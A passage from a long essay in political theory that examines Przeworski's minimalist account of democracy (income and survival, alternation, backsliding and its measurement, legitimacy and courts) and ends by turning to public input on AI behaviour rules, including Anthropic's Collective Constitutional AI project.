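Przeworski wrote that democracies "last forever" above an income of $6,000 per head. No democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina in 1976, when its income per head was $6,055. In a 1997 article, he and Fernando Limongi counted 736 years of democracy above that level without a breakdown. This doesn't establish that the risk is zero. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record is compatible with a risk of up to about 0.4 percent a year, at which a democracy would last about 245 years on average.

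Przeworski's explanation is that an extra dollar matters less to people who already have plenty, so the losers in a rich country have less reason to fight over economic policy. Two of his other findings fit his theory. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. They were most likely to survive when the head of government changed more than once every five years but less than once every two years.

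Przeworski attributes the weakness of presidential systems to the advantages of being president. Presidents who could and did run again won two times out of three, and most presidents left because of term limits rather than because voters removed them. He says the gap between presidential and parliamentary systems remains whatever else he controls for. But José Antonio Cheibub, who worked with him on these figures, later argued that presidential democracies are fragile mainly because they tend to follow military dictatorships. If Cheibub is right, a country with ambitious generals would gain little by switching to a parliamentary system.

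Thailand ended rich democracies' unbroken record of survival when its army overthrew elected governments in 2006 and again in 2014. Przeworski's lecture slides, *Democracy* (2024), date the exception to 2014. In a 2026 interview, Gultasli's *Professor Przeworski*, he says that Thailand was slightly richer than Argentina had been. One case just above Argentina's income hardly weakens the general link between wealth and democratic survival, but we can no longer name an income above which democracy is safe from coups.

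Thailand is an exception to the income rule but fits the rest of the theory fairly well. Thaksin Shinawatra's party won about three-quarters of the seats in 2005, and he or his allies won every general election from 2001 to 2011. Their main rivals, the Democrats, boycotted the elections that preceded both coups. Losers who don't expect to win have little reason to wait for the next election. Cleary and Öztürk, in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, compare Thailand with Bolivia, Ecuador, Turkey and Venezuela, and find that the opposition's choices significantly affected whether democracy survived. A poor electoral record may therefore tempt an opposition to give up on elections, but not every opposition does so.

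### The first handover and later ones

According to the slides, 555 elections and 320 coups have transferred power since the Second World War. Coups therefore account for more than a third of these transfers, which shows how recently force was a common way of changing a government. Many of the coups replaced one dictator with another, so the figures don't measure how often democracies fail.

Over a longer period, incumbents lost only about one national election in five, and fewer still handed over power peacefully, according to an estimate by Przeworski quoted in La Vie des idées's review of his book *Why Bother With Elections?* Przeworski (2014), in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, analysed about 3,000 elections since 1788. The first peaceful handover between parties took place in the United States in 1801. By 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia,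 had never had one.

Przeworski found that the first alternation in power is the hardest. It took nine elections on average, while the second took 3.4 more and the third another 2.3. His explanation is that a government which has never seen anyone lose power safely has to trust its enemies if it gives up power. He once told a reformer in Poland's communist party that the party would lose a competitive election. The man replied that what mattered was "what we would lose". Once a government has lost and its leaders have kept their freedom and property, the next government has less to fear.

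Breakdowns also become rarer with each alternation. German democracy fell in 1933 after three alternations, Chilean democracy in 1973 after five and Italian democracy in 1922 after six. No democracy in Przeworski's data fell after more than six, unless one counts France, which fell in 1940 after nine alternations and a military defeat by Germany.

We would expect these averages if countries learned from experience, but they could also arise if none did. Imagine a hundred countries, half of them calm and half troubled. Before each alternation, a calm country has a 2 percent chance of breaking down and a troubled one a 50 percent chance, and these chances never change. Before the first alternation, 26 percent of the countries break down. Most of these are troubled, so the rate among the rest falls to 18 percent before the second alternation, 12 percent before the third and 8 percent before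 the fourth, even though no country has become safer.

The link between wealth and democratic survival is open to a similar doubt, because wealth may keep the peace under any constitution. Przeworski suspects that rich autocracies are stable too, Singapore being the clearest example, but he calls this a conjecture because so few exist. Causation may also run from peace to alternation, since governments leave office more easily when their opponents don't hate them. His theory allows for this, because it holds that elections work only when the stakes and the balance of force are right. But these possibilities make it hard to tell how much of the peace elections themselves produce.

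### Elections that set off violence

Elections have made some countries more violent. Angola held an election in 1992 that was meant to end a long civil war, but the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi came second in the first round of the presidential vote, claimed fraud and went back to fighting. In Kenya, officials declared President Mwai Kibaki re-elected in December 2007 after a count that few people trusted, and an official inquiry attributed 1,133 deaths to the violence that followed. About 3,000 people died in Côte d'Ivoire after Laurent Gbagbo lost the 2010 election and refused to leave office. Local monitors counted more than 300 deaths in the unrest after Mozambique's election of October 2024, which kept in power the party that had governed since 1975.

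Dawn Brancati and Jack Snyder studied elections held after civil wars and found in 2013 that holding them early made renewed fighting more likely. The risk was lower where the fighters had disarmed or peacekeepers were present. This is roughly what Przeworski's model predicts, because a loser who still has an army can choose between waiting for the next election and fighting a war he might win. But the finding also means that an election can provoke the bloodshed it is supposed to prevent. In Angola, Savimbi rejected his defeat in an election held before his forces had disarmed.

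Argentina has a different problem. Its elections have been competitive and its governments have left when they lost, but it has still had political violence. Novillo (2025), in *Instituciones democráticas y violencia política*, lists incidents from the past 25 years, including an attack on Congress in 2017 and an attempt to assassinate the former president Cristina Fernández de Kirchner. He concludes that elections are not enough, and that both government and opposition must also restrain themselves so that their rivals can take part effectively. Schumpeter's condition of democratic self-control dealt mainly with the opposition, and Novillo's conclusion extends it to the government.

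Novillo's cases are too few to show that violence has increased, and a minimalist can reply that they fall outside Przeworski's argument, which is that elections stop organised groups from fighting over who governs. A lone gunman can act under any constitution. Argentina's armed forces seized power six times between 1930 and 1976 and have not done so since democracy returned in 1983. Still, Novillo is right that groups can accept every election result and also intimidate each other between elections. Przeworski's argument therefore doesn't establish everything that Popper's phrase "without bloodshed" implies.

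### Why voters let a government entrench itself

Most elected governments that endanger democracy now do so without soldiers. They take over courts, broadcasters and election offices, and keep holding elections that their opponents are less and less likely to win. Political scientists call this backsliding. In *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2019) ask why the people it will harm don't react in time.

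*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) sets out a model in which policies lie on a line and the electorate, which acts as one person, wants policy at 0. The electorate's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and 0. The incumbent prefers a point somewhere between 0 and 1. At each election he faces a new challenger, who is either a moderate at 0 or an extremist at −1. The incumbent can also tilt the rules to raise his chance of staying in office after the electorate turns against him, and these advantages accumulate. Voters in this model value democracy only because it gives them the chance to replace the incumbent when a better challenger appears.

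A simplified example with invented figures shows the trade-off. Suppose half of all challengers are moderates, but the current one is an extremist. If the incumbent tilts the rules and stays in office, he will have an 80 percent chance of keeping power at the next election even if voters reject him. Voters consider only this term and the next, and they expect that the extremist would not tilt the rules himself.

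- An incumbent at 0.5 costs the electorate 0.25 this term and an average of about 0.23 next term, a total of 0.48.
- An incumbent at 0.95 costs it about 0.90 this term and 0.81 next term, a total of 1.71.
- The extremist costs it 1 this term and an average of 0.5 next term, because half the time a moderate will be available to replace him. The total is 1.5.

The electorate keeps the incumbent at 0.5 even though it can see what he is doing to the rules. It votes out the incumbent at 0.95, accepting slightly worse policy today, because it prefers an extremist it can remove.

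The first case is close to what Luo and Przeworski call populism, in which citizens like the incumbent so much that they knowingly let him entrench himself. The second resembles the beginning of what they call polarization, in which citizens oppose the incumbent however bad the challenger is, so he can stay in office only by cheating. He has nothing to lose by cheating, and because citizens expect him to do it, they have even more reason to oppose him. Democracy is safe from both dangers only when the available politicians are neither very appealing nor very unappealing. Even then, citizens have to let a more appealing incumbent gain some security in office, presumably because an incumbent who expects to lose whatever he does has no reason not to cheat.

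The model explains how a democracy can decay even when nobody misunderstands anything. Its main limitation is that it represents the electorate as a single person. In a country with two hostile camps, one may adore the incumbent while the other would vote for anyone else, so both of the model's dangers could be present at once. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Milan Svolik in which voters are divided. They dislike manipulation, but those with extreme views tolerate it to get the policies they want. In his model, a more polarised electorate therefore gives more support to a leader who cheats.

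Survey evidence supports part of this. In the 2026 interview, Przeworski recalls that Matthew Graham and Svolik found only about 6 percent of Americans unwilling to accept any violation of democratic rules in exchange for policies they like. But he also cites work by Carlos Boix and others in which people firmly refuse to give up democracy altogether. If voters tolerate small violations and reject large ones, a patient leader will commit many small ones. Przeworski adds that an opposition that takes to the streets just after losing an election looks undemocratic, but if it waits until everyone can see the danger, the government may be too strong to remove.

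### Measuring the decline

How many countries are backsliding depends heavily on who is measuring. V-Dem, the Varieties of Democracy project at the University of Gothenburg, relies mainly on experts, who answer questions such as whether an election was free and fair. Its 2025 report counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, with 72 percent of the world's people living in autocracies. Gultasli cites a recent V-Dem report with similar findings.

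Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, suspected that some of the decline might come from changes in the experts' standards. V-Dem corrects for coders who are harsher than others, but its method assumes that each coder stays equally harsh over time. If years of alarming news make every expert a little harsher, democracy scores will fall even if nothing else changes. Little and Meng therefore looked for facts that need hardly any judgment:

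- The rate at which governing parties lose elections has been roughly constant since the late 1990s.
- Winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, fallen.
- Leaders reached a term limit 234 times between 2000 and 2018. They tried to evade it in 60 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over time.
- The number of journalists in jail has risen since about 2000, but the number murdered has fallen since about 2008.

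For a minimalist, the most important measure is how often governments lose elections, since a government that entrenches itself should stop losing. But this rate can stay constant even as cheating increases. Suppose governments used to lose a third of elections. Voters have since become angrier and would now vote out half of all governments in fair contests, but cheating saves a third of those. Governments still lose a third of elections. Little and Meng acknowledge that turnover also reflects other things, such as how well incumbents govern, and that leaders may have moved to methods too subtle for their data to detect. They argue that anyone who claims a global decline in democracy should have to prove it.

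Much of the gap comes from counting people instead of countries. V-Dem classifies India, with nearly a fifth of the world's population, as an autocracy. If it didn't, its figure of 72 percent would be about 54. Przeworski's slides also list India among the backsliders, yet its governing party lost its majority in the 2024 election and now depends on allies. Little and Meng's index also falls from about 2018 when they weight it by population, but the weighted index doesn't fall when they leave out India and China.

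*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) reaches an intermediate conclusion. It uses observable facts to predict the scores in three well-known indices, and finds that backsliding began later and was milder than some of them suggest, with at most a modest fall in the average level of democracy. That seems the most reasonable reading for now. Both sides agree that democracy has declined in particular countries, as Little and Meng (2024) note in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*.

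### Handovers since 2020

The most closely watched handovers of these years were disorderly. Donald Trump refused to accept that he had lost the American election of 2020, and on 6 January 2021 his supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the result. Joe Biden took office two weeks later, and in January 2025 he handed power back to Trump without incident. In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro lost narrowly in 2022. His supporters attacked government buildings a week after his successor took office, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to 27 years in prison for plotting a coup. Punishing coup plotters may deter others, but by Przeworski's reasoning it also gives a future president who has broken the law a stronger motive to stay in power.

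Elsewhere, losing governments left office. Zambia's president conceded in 2021, and Poland's governing party gave up power in 2023. In Ghana, the governing party's candidate conceded in 2024 before officials announced the result, in the country's fourth change of party since 2000. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, but parliament voted it down within hours, the constitutional court removed him, and the opposition won the election that followed. In Venezuela, however, the authorities declared Nicolás Maduro the winner of the July 2024 election, although the opposition published tally sheets from most polling stations showing that it had won easily. Maduro began a new term the following January.

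After Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, it weakened the courts and the press. Political Violence at Glance's *The Anatomy of Backsliding*, written during the COVID pandemic, judged that the country had "probably crossed the line into authoritarianism". In 2026 Orbán's party lost an election. Under the rule that a government must be able to lose, this defeat is evidence that Hungary was a democracy all along, though a government can also lose an unfair election. The political scientist Javier Corrales, in ECPS's *Prof. Corrales*, says that contests heavily rigged for the incumbent often remain competitive, and that such governments try to persuade people that voting against them is pointless. Hungary's opposition may have won in spite of the rules, in which case its victory is better evidence about its voters than about the fairness of the system.

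Przeworski takes these defeats as evidence that democracies can preserve themselves. He told Gultasli, "I do not believe there is a worldwide crisis of democracy." He dismissed V-Dem's claim about the world's population as false and said that more countries are democratic today than ever before. He thinks the weakening of old parties and the rise of new ones on the right are unprecedented. But in his view, parties with fascist roots have not threatened democracy when they governed or joined coalitions in Italy, Austria and Sweden. He regards public discontent as normal because about half the voters dislike the result of any election and many of the rest are disappointed later.

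Historical evidence gives Przeworski some support. *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers 1920 to 2019, finds that democracies that backslid survived more often than they broke down, and that wealth and party competition both protected them. But he goes too far when he says that Thailand is the only democracy to have suffered a coup since about 2000. Soldiers removed elected presidents in Honduras in 2009 and Mali in 2012, and most observers had considered both countries democracies.

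He also makes one large exception to his optimism, the United States, where he thinks democracy "is truly in danger". By his own statistics, though, it ought to be among the safest democracies in the world, because it is several times richer than Argentina was in 1976 and its parties have exchanged the presidency more than a dozen times since the Civil War.

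## Whether a competitive election gives rulers the right to rule

Leaders of a government that loses an election may leave office because they expect to lose a fight or because they believe they should. Neither reason establishes whether they have a duty to leave. In December 2000, the US Supreme Court stopped a recount in Florida, and Al Gore lost the presidency to George W. Bush. Gore said he strongly disagreed with the court but accepted the outcome as final. We could know what he would have gained by holding out, or what he believed about courts and elections, without knowing whether he ought to have conceded.

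Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* sets out how the American philosopher David Estlund defines legitimacy and authority. A state has legitimacy if it may enforce its laws because of how it made them, and authority if its commands can create moral duties. A state could have legitimacy without authority. It might be entitled to collect a tax by force even if a citizen who hides from the collector does nothing wrong.

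Przeworski's argument that elections keep the peace is about obedience. A party waiting for its turn in office can obey while thinking the arrangement a sham. He says less about whether people believe their rulers have a right to rule, but one of his examples suggests that rulers can win that belief without elections. In Democracy Paradox's *Adam Przeworski Asks Who Decides What is Democratic* (2025), he imagines a Miss Zhou in southern China who is content with her growing income and stays out of politics. She may well accept her rulers more readily than a disappointed voter in a democracy does.

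Przeworski is openly doubtful about a duty to obey. He rejects the view, which Viehoff describes in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, that citizens have a moral duty to obey at least some democratic laws because an egalitarian procedure produced them. He cites Kelsen, who observed that even if nobody counts for more than anybody else, it doesn't follow that the majority should get its way.

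Yet Przeworski also writes that voting "authorizes compulsion", which sounds like a claim about moral rights but is probably only a claim about rules. The rules of chess authorise a player to capture an undefended queen, though nobody has a moral duty to play chess. Similarly, an election determines whose orders soldiers and tax collectors should follow under the rules. This reading makes Przeworski consistent, but it gives citizens no reason to obey the winners beyond the consequences of disobeying them.

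### Prudence and duty

Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* that force can never create a duty. Someone stopped by a robber at the edge of a wood has to hand over his purse, but he would have no duty to do so if he could hide it. A party that accepts defeat only because the winners have more fighters is in much the same position.

In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund worries that searching for procedures everyone will accept might amount to giving in to the force that large numbers of discontented citizens could unleash. He imagines one person who rejects the laws because he insists on being king, and another who rejects any law the pope has not endorsed. Estlund thinks their objections would carry no great moral weight even if such people were numerous. In Przeworski's model, their numbers would matter a lot. Ten thousand armed monarchists can extract concessions that an equal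 number of unarmed citizens with a better case cannot. This is probably true as a prediction, but treating it as an account of what people are entitled to would reward them for being dangerous.

A minimalist can offer the loser a better reason than fear to accept the result. If a rebellion would kill thousands of people, the loser has a moral reason not to start one, even if he would survive and win. But a duty not to start a war is too narrow to require a shopkeeper to pay her taxes, because quietly under-reporting her income endangers nobody's life. People living under a dictator who keeps order would have the same duty.

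The American philosopher Joshua Cohen bases the right to rule on public reasoning. Estlund quotes him as saying that outcomes are legitimate if and only if equals would agree on them after freely considering the alternatives and the reasons for each. On this view, a loser should obey because the law has a justification she could accept, not because the winners are stronger. Przeworski replies that votes, not reasons, authorise coercion, since some people will still disagree after all the reasons have been given.

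Cohen's formula partly escapes this reply because it concerns what people *would* agree to under ideal conditions. As Estlund points out, that makes it a standard independent of any actual debate. A law could win a vote after months of argument and still fail the test. But both sides of a dispute about abortion will usually believe that free and reasonable equals would come to agree with them. Each side then has a reason to obey the laws it already thinks justified, but little reason to obey the others. Cohen explains well what losers may complain about, but Przeworski is right that people need some way to settle the matter before those complaints are resolved.

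### Estlund's coin

Przeworski tosses a coin to show that peace does not require governments to represent anyone. Estlund (1997), in *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, uses one to argue that fairness cannot explain the right to rule:

1. Suppose that democratic decisions are legitimate because majority rule is a fair procedure.
2. Tossing a coin between two options is also fair. "Nothing could be fairer."
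3. Choosing laws by coin toss would give people no strong moral reason to obey and officials no strong warrant to use force.
4. Therefore the fairness of majority rule does not give its decisions much legitimacy.

Adding discussion does not help to justify voting if fairness is still all that matters. Citizens could debate for a month and then pick at random from the proposals that anyone still supported. This might even look fairer than voting, because an unpopular proposal would have the same chance as a popular one.

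Estlund concludes that voting must have some tendency to find good answers. He holds that a law is legitimate if it comes from a fair procedure that can be shown, in terms acceptable to every reasonable citizen, to be better than chance and the best available at finding good answers. The law can still be mistaken, so an outvoted citizen can obey it and go on thinking that the majority was wrong. This is closer to how losing an election feels than Rousseau's view that she should conclude she had been wrong about the general will.

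Estlund's theory depends on voters doing better than chance, which Schumpeter would not have accepted. The majority in a large group of independent voters is very likely to be right if each voter is right more often than not. But if 101 independent voters each have only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time, far less often than a coin toss. Estlund needs a reason to expect voters to do better than chance on most political questions, and the evidence about their opinions supports that expectation only for some.

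Another argument for majority rule over a coin toss doesn't assume that political questions have correct answers. Kelsen argued in *The Essence and Value of Democracy* (1929) that the value of democracy is liberty, in the sense of people living under laws they helped make and agree with. When people disagree, not everyone can have this, so the next best thing is for as many as possible to have it. Suppose six hundred townspeople want a road and four hundred don't. Majority rule leaves four hundred living with a decision they oppose, while a coin toss leaves five hundred on average. A rule requiring two-thirds approval would block the road and leave six hundred living with a decision they oppose.

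This supplies the step from equality to majority rule that Kelsen said equality alone could not. Przeworski quotes Kelsen on that gap, but his 1999 essay leaves out the argument Kelsen used to fill it. The argument works best when there are two options. With more, majority preferences may cycle, so that most people would prefer some other option to the one chosen. The argument also gives the outvoted four hundred no reason to feel free. At most, they can recognise that any other rule would have imposed something unwelcome on more people.

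Przeworski's 2024 essay gives him a different reply to Estlund. He now finds democracy's intrinsic value in citizens' capacity to choose governments, and choosing rulers by coin toss, as in his 1999 argument, would take that capacity away. He has not worked out why the capacity matters. When the podcast's host asked him why democracy is important if people can be happy without it, he spoke of expressing one's views in public and watching election results come in. He said there was something deep in it, but "I can't tell what it is."

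### Minorities that never win

Przeworski tells losers that their defeats are temporary as long as democracy survives. Americans who hated the result in 2000 could hope for 2004, and after a worse loss that year they could hope for 2008, when Barack Obama won. This is good advice for people who make up nearly half of the electorate, but it offers little to a group that always loses.

In Northern Ireland, Catholics were about a third of the population. The Ulster Unionist Party, which drew its support from Protestants, won every election to the regional parliament from 1921 to 1969, and abolished proportional representation for those elections in 1929. By the time the British government suspended the parliament in 1972, a conflict had begun that would kill about 3,500 people. It had several causes, including discrimination in housing and jobs and a dispute over which country the region should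 belong to. But Catholics who wanted a change of government also had no reason to expect that waiting for another election would bring one.

A minimalist can say that the theory predicted this, because Przeworski tells losers to wait only "as long as we have a chance". The theory deals less well with a minority too weak to fight. Suppose a group of 5 percent loses every election and stays quiet because it has no hope of winning a war. The country holds competitive elections and nobody dies, so by Popper's standard nothing has gone wrong. A minority can also lose permanently while governments alternate, if both main parties ignore the issue it cares about most.

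Kelsen tried to address this difficulty through compromise. He wanted proportional representation, and he thought parliamentary procedure would then push decisions towards the middle. The minority in his system has some influence in every term, whereas in Schumpeter's the majority can take everything until voters remove it, and the losers get their share later, if at all. Kelsen added that a majority could not dictate to a minority for long, because people with no influence would eventually stop taking part.

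That last argument again protects only minorities whose withdrawal would do harm. Kelsen also thought that compromise requires a fairly uniform culture, but a society with such a culture needs compromise least. Since 1998, though, Northern Ireland's main communities have had a right to share executive office, and the arrangement has often broken down without a return to war. It gives a permanent minority a share of office, which the promise of alternation cannot.

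### Whether discussion improves what people want

Deliberative theorists also object that minimalists count preferences without asking where they came from. Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017) point out that teams competing in an election usually inform voters only when it is to their advantage. A government that obtained consent by misleading people can hardly claim that this consent gives it a right to rule.

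Przeworski accepts that preferences change during politics, but he doubts that more discussion would change them for the better. In *Deliberation and Ideological Domination* (1998), he defines deliberation as discussion intended to change the preferences on which people act. Deliberation is political if it ends in a decision that binds the community, and democratic only if people make that decision by voting. If a dictator listens to a debate and then decides, the deliberation is political but not democratic. This definition does not imply that the speakers are honest or that the listeners end up better informed.

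Suppose a woman wants cheaper medical care and correctly believes that a proposed reform would lower her bills. An insurance company that would lose money from the reform persuades her that it would raise her bills, so she votes against it. The company has changed her belief about cause and effect but not her aims, and she now acts in its interest and against her own. *Thinking through Democracy* (Neblo 2005) quotes Przeworski's complaint that no account of deliberation he knew of allowed someone with a true technical belief to acquire a false one through communication.

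Neblo calls this a remarkable claim, because the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, the best-known advocate of deliberation, wrote at length about how power distorts communication. For Habermas and Cohen, deliberation is a standard for judging actual debates, and the insurance company's campaign fails it. Neblo still thinks Przeworski is right to ask for evidence that people will vote on good reasons after a free and equal discussion. The ideal would be a poor guide to practice if attempts to reach it usually made things worse.

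The evidence does not fully support either side. The political scientist Susan Stokes adopts Przeworski's definition and looks for situations in which deliberation produces perverse results. *Deliberative Distortions?* examines whether discussion makes people conform, polarises them or lets some participants dominate, and finds that the answer depends on how organisers design the discussion. A moderated meeting with balanced briefings may therefore avoid much of what Przeworski fears. But somebody has to choose the moderator and write the briefings, and interested parties, such as insurance companies, would want to influence both.

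Przeworski's critique of deliberation also applies to elections. A company can mislead voters during a campaign at least as easily as in a meeting where someone is present to contradict it. He shows that deliberation cannot be trusted to purify preferences, which weakens the case for replacing elections with it, but he does not show that preferences formed in a campaign give the winners any right to rule.

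### Domination, opposition and capture

Several political theorists have kept Schumpeter's competitive model and tried to give it a moral purpose. The best known is Ian Shapiro, who wrote in 1996 that democracy will lose its legitimacy if it does not improve the lives of those who appeal to it. Przeworski cites that remark as an example of the "unless democracy is x" statements he dislikes. In *The State of Democratic Theory*, Shapiro argues that democracy should aim to minimise domination, and he considers Schumpeter's model a useful start that needs radical additions.

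One of these additions, proposed in *The State of Democratic Theory*, would give people whose basic interests are at risk extra power to delay a decision, appeal against it or veto it. If a town voted to close its only dialysis clinic, the patients could force a delay and make officials hear them, but people who merely liked the building could not. This would help a permanent minority more than another election would. However, landlords facing rent control would say that their basic interests are at risk too, and someone would have to decide whether they are right.

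According to LSE's *Book Review* (2016), Shapiro's *Politics against Domination* defends competitive, majoritarian democracy against the philosopher Philip Pettit, who relies on judicial review and supermajorities to prevent domination. Shapiro does not want judges to have a general power to overrule majorities. He thinks people are quick to recognise oppression even when they cannot agree on a theory of justice. That gives voters and parties something to compete over without a shared conception of the common good.

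Kirshner (2022), in *Legitimate Opposition*, argues that political competition is valuable even where it is unfair. In the practice he describes, rulers allow rivals to challenge and replace them peacefully, and the losers do not sabotage the winners. New Books Network's *Legitimate Opposition* explains that he bases the value of this practice on political agency, roughly people's ability to act in politics for their own ends. Gladstone's campaign of 1879 would be an example, although most adults in Britain could not vote. Kirshner's view gives Disraeli a strong reason not to arrest Gladstone, but it gives a woman without a vote much less reason to obey whichever of them won.

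In *The Dispersion of Power*, Samuel Bagg (2024) drops the idea of popular rule altogether. He argues that elections cannot achieve it but do prevent the most extreme forms of tyranny. He values democracy as a defence against state capture, the use of public power for private or factional ends at the expense of a broader public interest. *Avoiding Capture*, a review of the book, gives his example of a construction firm that makes huge profits without building a working railway. We can see that something has gone wrong without a theory of the perfect transport policy. This judgement relies on a common good, but a modest one that Schumpeter's arguments do not refute.

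Bagg's account explains better than Przeworski's why rule by a competent autocrat is a bad idea. Proposals to select leaders by merit, or to license voters as we license drivers, would let the people in power choose their successors or their electorate, and they would use that power to entrench themselves. But elections alone cannot stop the rich from capturing the state, so Bagg also wants limits on concentrated wealth, redistribution, and organisations through which poorer people can fight back. For example, he suggests making the very rich prove, perhaps to a jury of citizens, that they have paid a fair amount of tax. He distrusts consultation for much the same reason as Przeworski. Officials set the agenda in advance, formal neutrality hides differences in resources, and the result looks more legitimate than it is.

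The review objects that Bagg pays little attention to electoral systems, and that divisions between the very rich and everyone else are not the only ones that matter in politics. In Northern Ireland, for example, taxing the wealthy would not have given Catholics a share in government.

Shapiro, Kirshner and Bagg all give moral reasons to protect competition, and these are better reasons than fear. They apply most directly to people who could damage the institution, such as generals, ministers and party leaders. The shopkeeper with her tax return is harder to persuade, because she could accept everything Bagg says about capture and still doubt that her small evasion affects it.

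### A government that curbs the courts

These disagreements matter in practice when an elected government limits the power of judges. Suppose a government follows the correct procedure to remove the constitutional court's power to strike down laws on welfare, religion and abortion. It leaves the electoral rules alone and holds the next election on time. For a minimalist, this is democratic. Schumpeter wrote that there cannot be any legal limits to what a parliament may decide, though he wanted it to restrain itself. If voters dislike the change, they can elect a government that will reverse it.

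The minimalist verdict changes if the government also replaces the judges who settle disputed elections. Przeworski regards courts as guardians of democracy in the minimalist sense, because they make sure politicians obey the rules of electoral competition. He accepts that competition has many preconditions, including free speech, neutral election officials and a predictable legal system, and that his conception is therefore not so minimal.

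Przeworski calls someone a maximalist if they think democracy must also realise values such as equality or freedom of conscience. A maximalist may condemn both changes to the courts. A more cautious one may concede that the first is democratic but call it unconstitutional, arguing that the people's will resides in the constitution and not in a passing majority. But a minimalist who cannot find a will of the people in last year's election has no better reason to find one in a constitution that earlier politicians wrote.

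Maximalists also disagree with each other. India's constitution promises social and economic justice as well as liberty. In 1951 its provisional parliament amended the constitution to protect land reform from the courts. Someone who puts social justice first could call that a victory for democracy, while someone who thinks democracy must protect property could call it an attack on it. Przeworski asks who is to decide between them, and adds that the courts can't settle the matter if the government has packed them.

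Poland became a test case for both views after the Law and Justice party took office in 2015. The party filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its own appointees and created a Supreme Court chamber, staffed by newly appointed judges, to rule on the validity of elections. In 2024 Przeworski argued that the party's policies against abortion and gay rights had won the support of voting majorities in reasonably free elections. In the 2025 interview he said that the party had taken "standard, classical, anti-democratic measures", including an attempt to dismantle the judicial system. These statements are compatible because the first is about policies and the second is about the means of removing a government.

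But abortion falls on both sides of that line. The reshaped Constitutional Tribunal, not parliament, imposed the near-total ban of 2020. The party also never won a majority of votes; Przeworski puts its 2019 share at 43.6 percent. A minimalist therefore has grounds to question the ban without appealing to women's rights.

Przeworski warns against judging by results, such as inferring that Poland's elections had been open all along because Law and Justice lost in 2023 and left office. In 2006 Silvio Berlusconi's Italian government enabled citizens abroad to vote, evidently hoping to gain from it, but their votes helped to defeat him. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan made it easier for Turks abroad to vote in 2014, and those in Germany became reliable supporters. The same measure can look generous, cynical or foolish depending on when one judges it. A minimalist has to judge an attack on the courts by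 its likely effect on later elections, and reasonable people can disagree about that prediction.

Hans Kelsen helped to write the Austrian constitution of 1920, which set up one of the world's first constitutional courts, and he served on that court. He thought a minority had a vital interest in a body that could make the majority follow the rules of legislation. The governing parties reorganised the court, and Kelsen lost his seat in 1930. Austria held a free election that November. In 1933 Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss shut down parliament and then disabled the court before it could rule on his decrees. Austria did not hold another free national election until 1945. The changes to the court made the dictatorship easier to establish, though they did not cause it.

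Acting early has its own dangers. In January 1992 Algeria's rulers cancelled the second round of a parliamentary election because Islamists were likely to win. The rulers claimed to be saving democracy. The civil war that followed killed more than 100,000 people. Nobody can know whether the Islamists would have held another election. Przeworski asks, without answering, who has the right to decide that a people is voting to destroy its democracy.

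He does advise oppositions that "minimalism unites, maximalism divides." Poland's opposition parties disagreed about abortion, so they agreed to defend democracy first and fight over abortion afterwards. They won the election, but in July 2024 parliament voted 218 to 215 against a bill to decriminalise helping with abortions. The bill's supporters lost under the democratic procedure they had helped to defend, because some members of the new governing coalition voted against them.

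Calling a law democratic does not imply that anyone should obey it. In 2020 a disciplinary chamber that Law and Justice had created suspended the judge Igor Tuleya, who refused to recognise it as a court. A maximalist would say Tuleya owed the chamber no obedience because it was undemocratic. A minimalist could call the law that created the chamber democratic, as Przeworski does with a French immigration law he finds repulsive, and still think Tuleya was right not to recognise it.

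## What follows for demands that AI reflect popular values

Companies that make language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write rules for how the models should behave. The rules affect whether a model will draft an attack on a politician, describe a sex scene or contradict a user who believes a conspiracy theory. They affect hundreds of millions of people, though nobody elected those who write them. Many researchers, and some of the companies, think the public should have a say in the rules.

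### From the will of humanity to rules for a chatbot

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) makes a very ambitious version of the demand that AI reflect popular values. It argues that the most powerful systems people create should align the future with the will of humanity, and that new tools for mass discussion could help discover that will. Its bibliography includes Riker's *Liberalism against Populism*, which denies that voting can reveal such a will.

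In 2004 the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should act on the wishes people would have "if we knew more, thought faster", but only where those wishes agree. These improved wishes resemble Rousseau's general will, since both can differ from what people say they want. If Schumpeter was right that argument cannot settle disputes about ultimate values, the improved wishes might agree on very little. Claims about what they are would also be hard to check.

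Other proposals concern institutions. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a "democratic deficit" in which a handful of scientists largely decide which values leading models have, and suggests consulting bodies of randomly selected citizens. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) says that democratic control raises questions about institutions and procedures that nobody can answer just by aggregating feedback. It cites a framework that ranks projects from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. The two best-known company projects belong near the minimal-consultation end.

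### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to train a model on rules from the public. Anthropic already used a method called constitutional AI, in which staff write a list of principles known as the constitution. During training, a grading model compares two answers to a question and selects the one that better fits a principle. The model being trained learns to produce answers like the selected ones.

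*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project replaced the staff's list. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and proposals this kind of training could not carry out, 275 statements remained.

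Software then sorted the participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. Starting from the highest score, they kept statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other would have scored 0.72 and just missed it.

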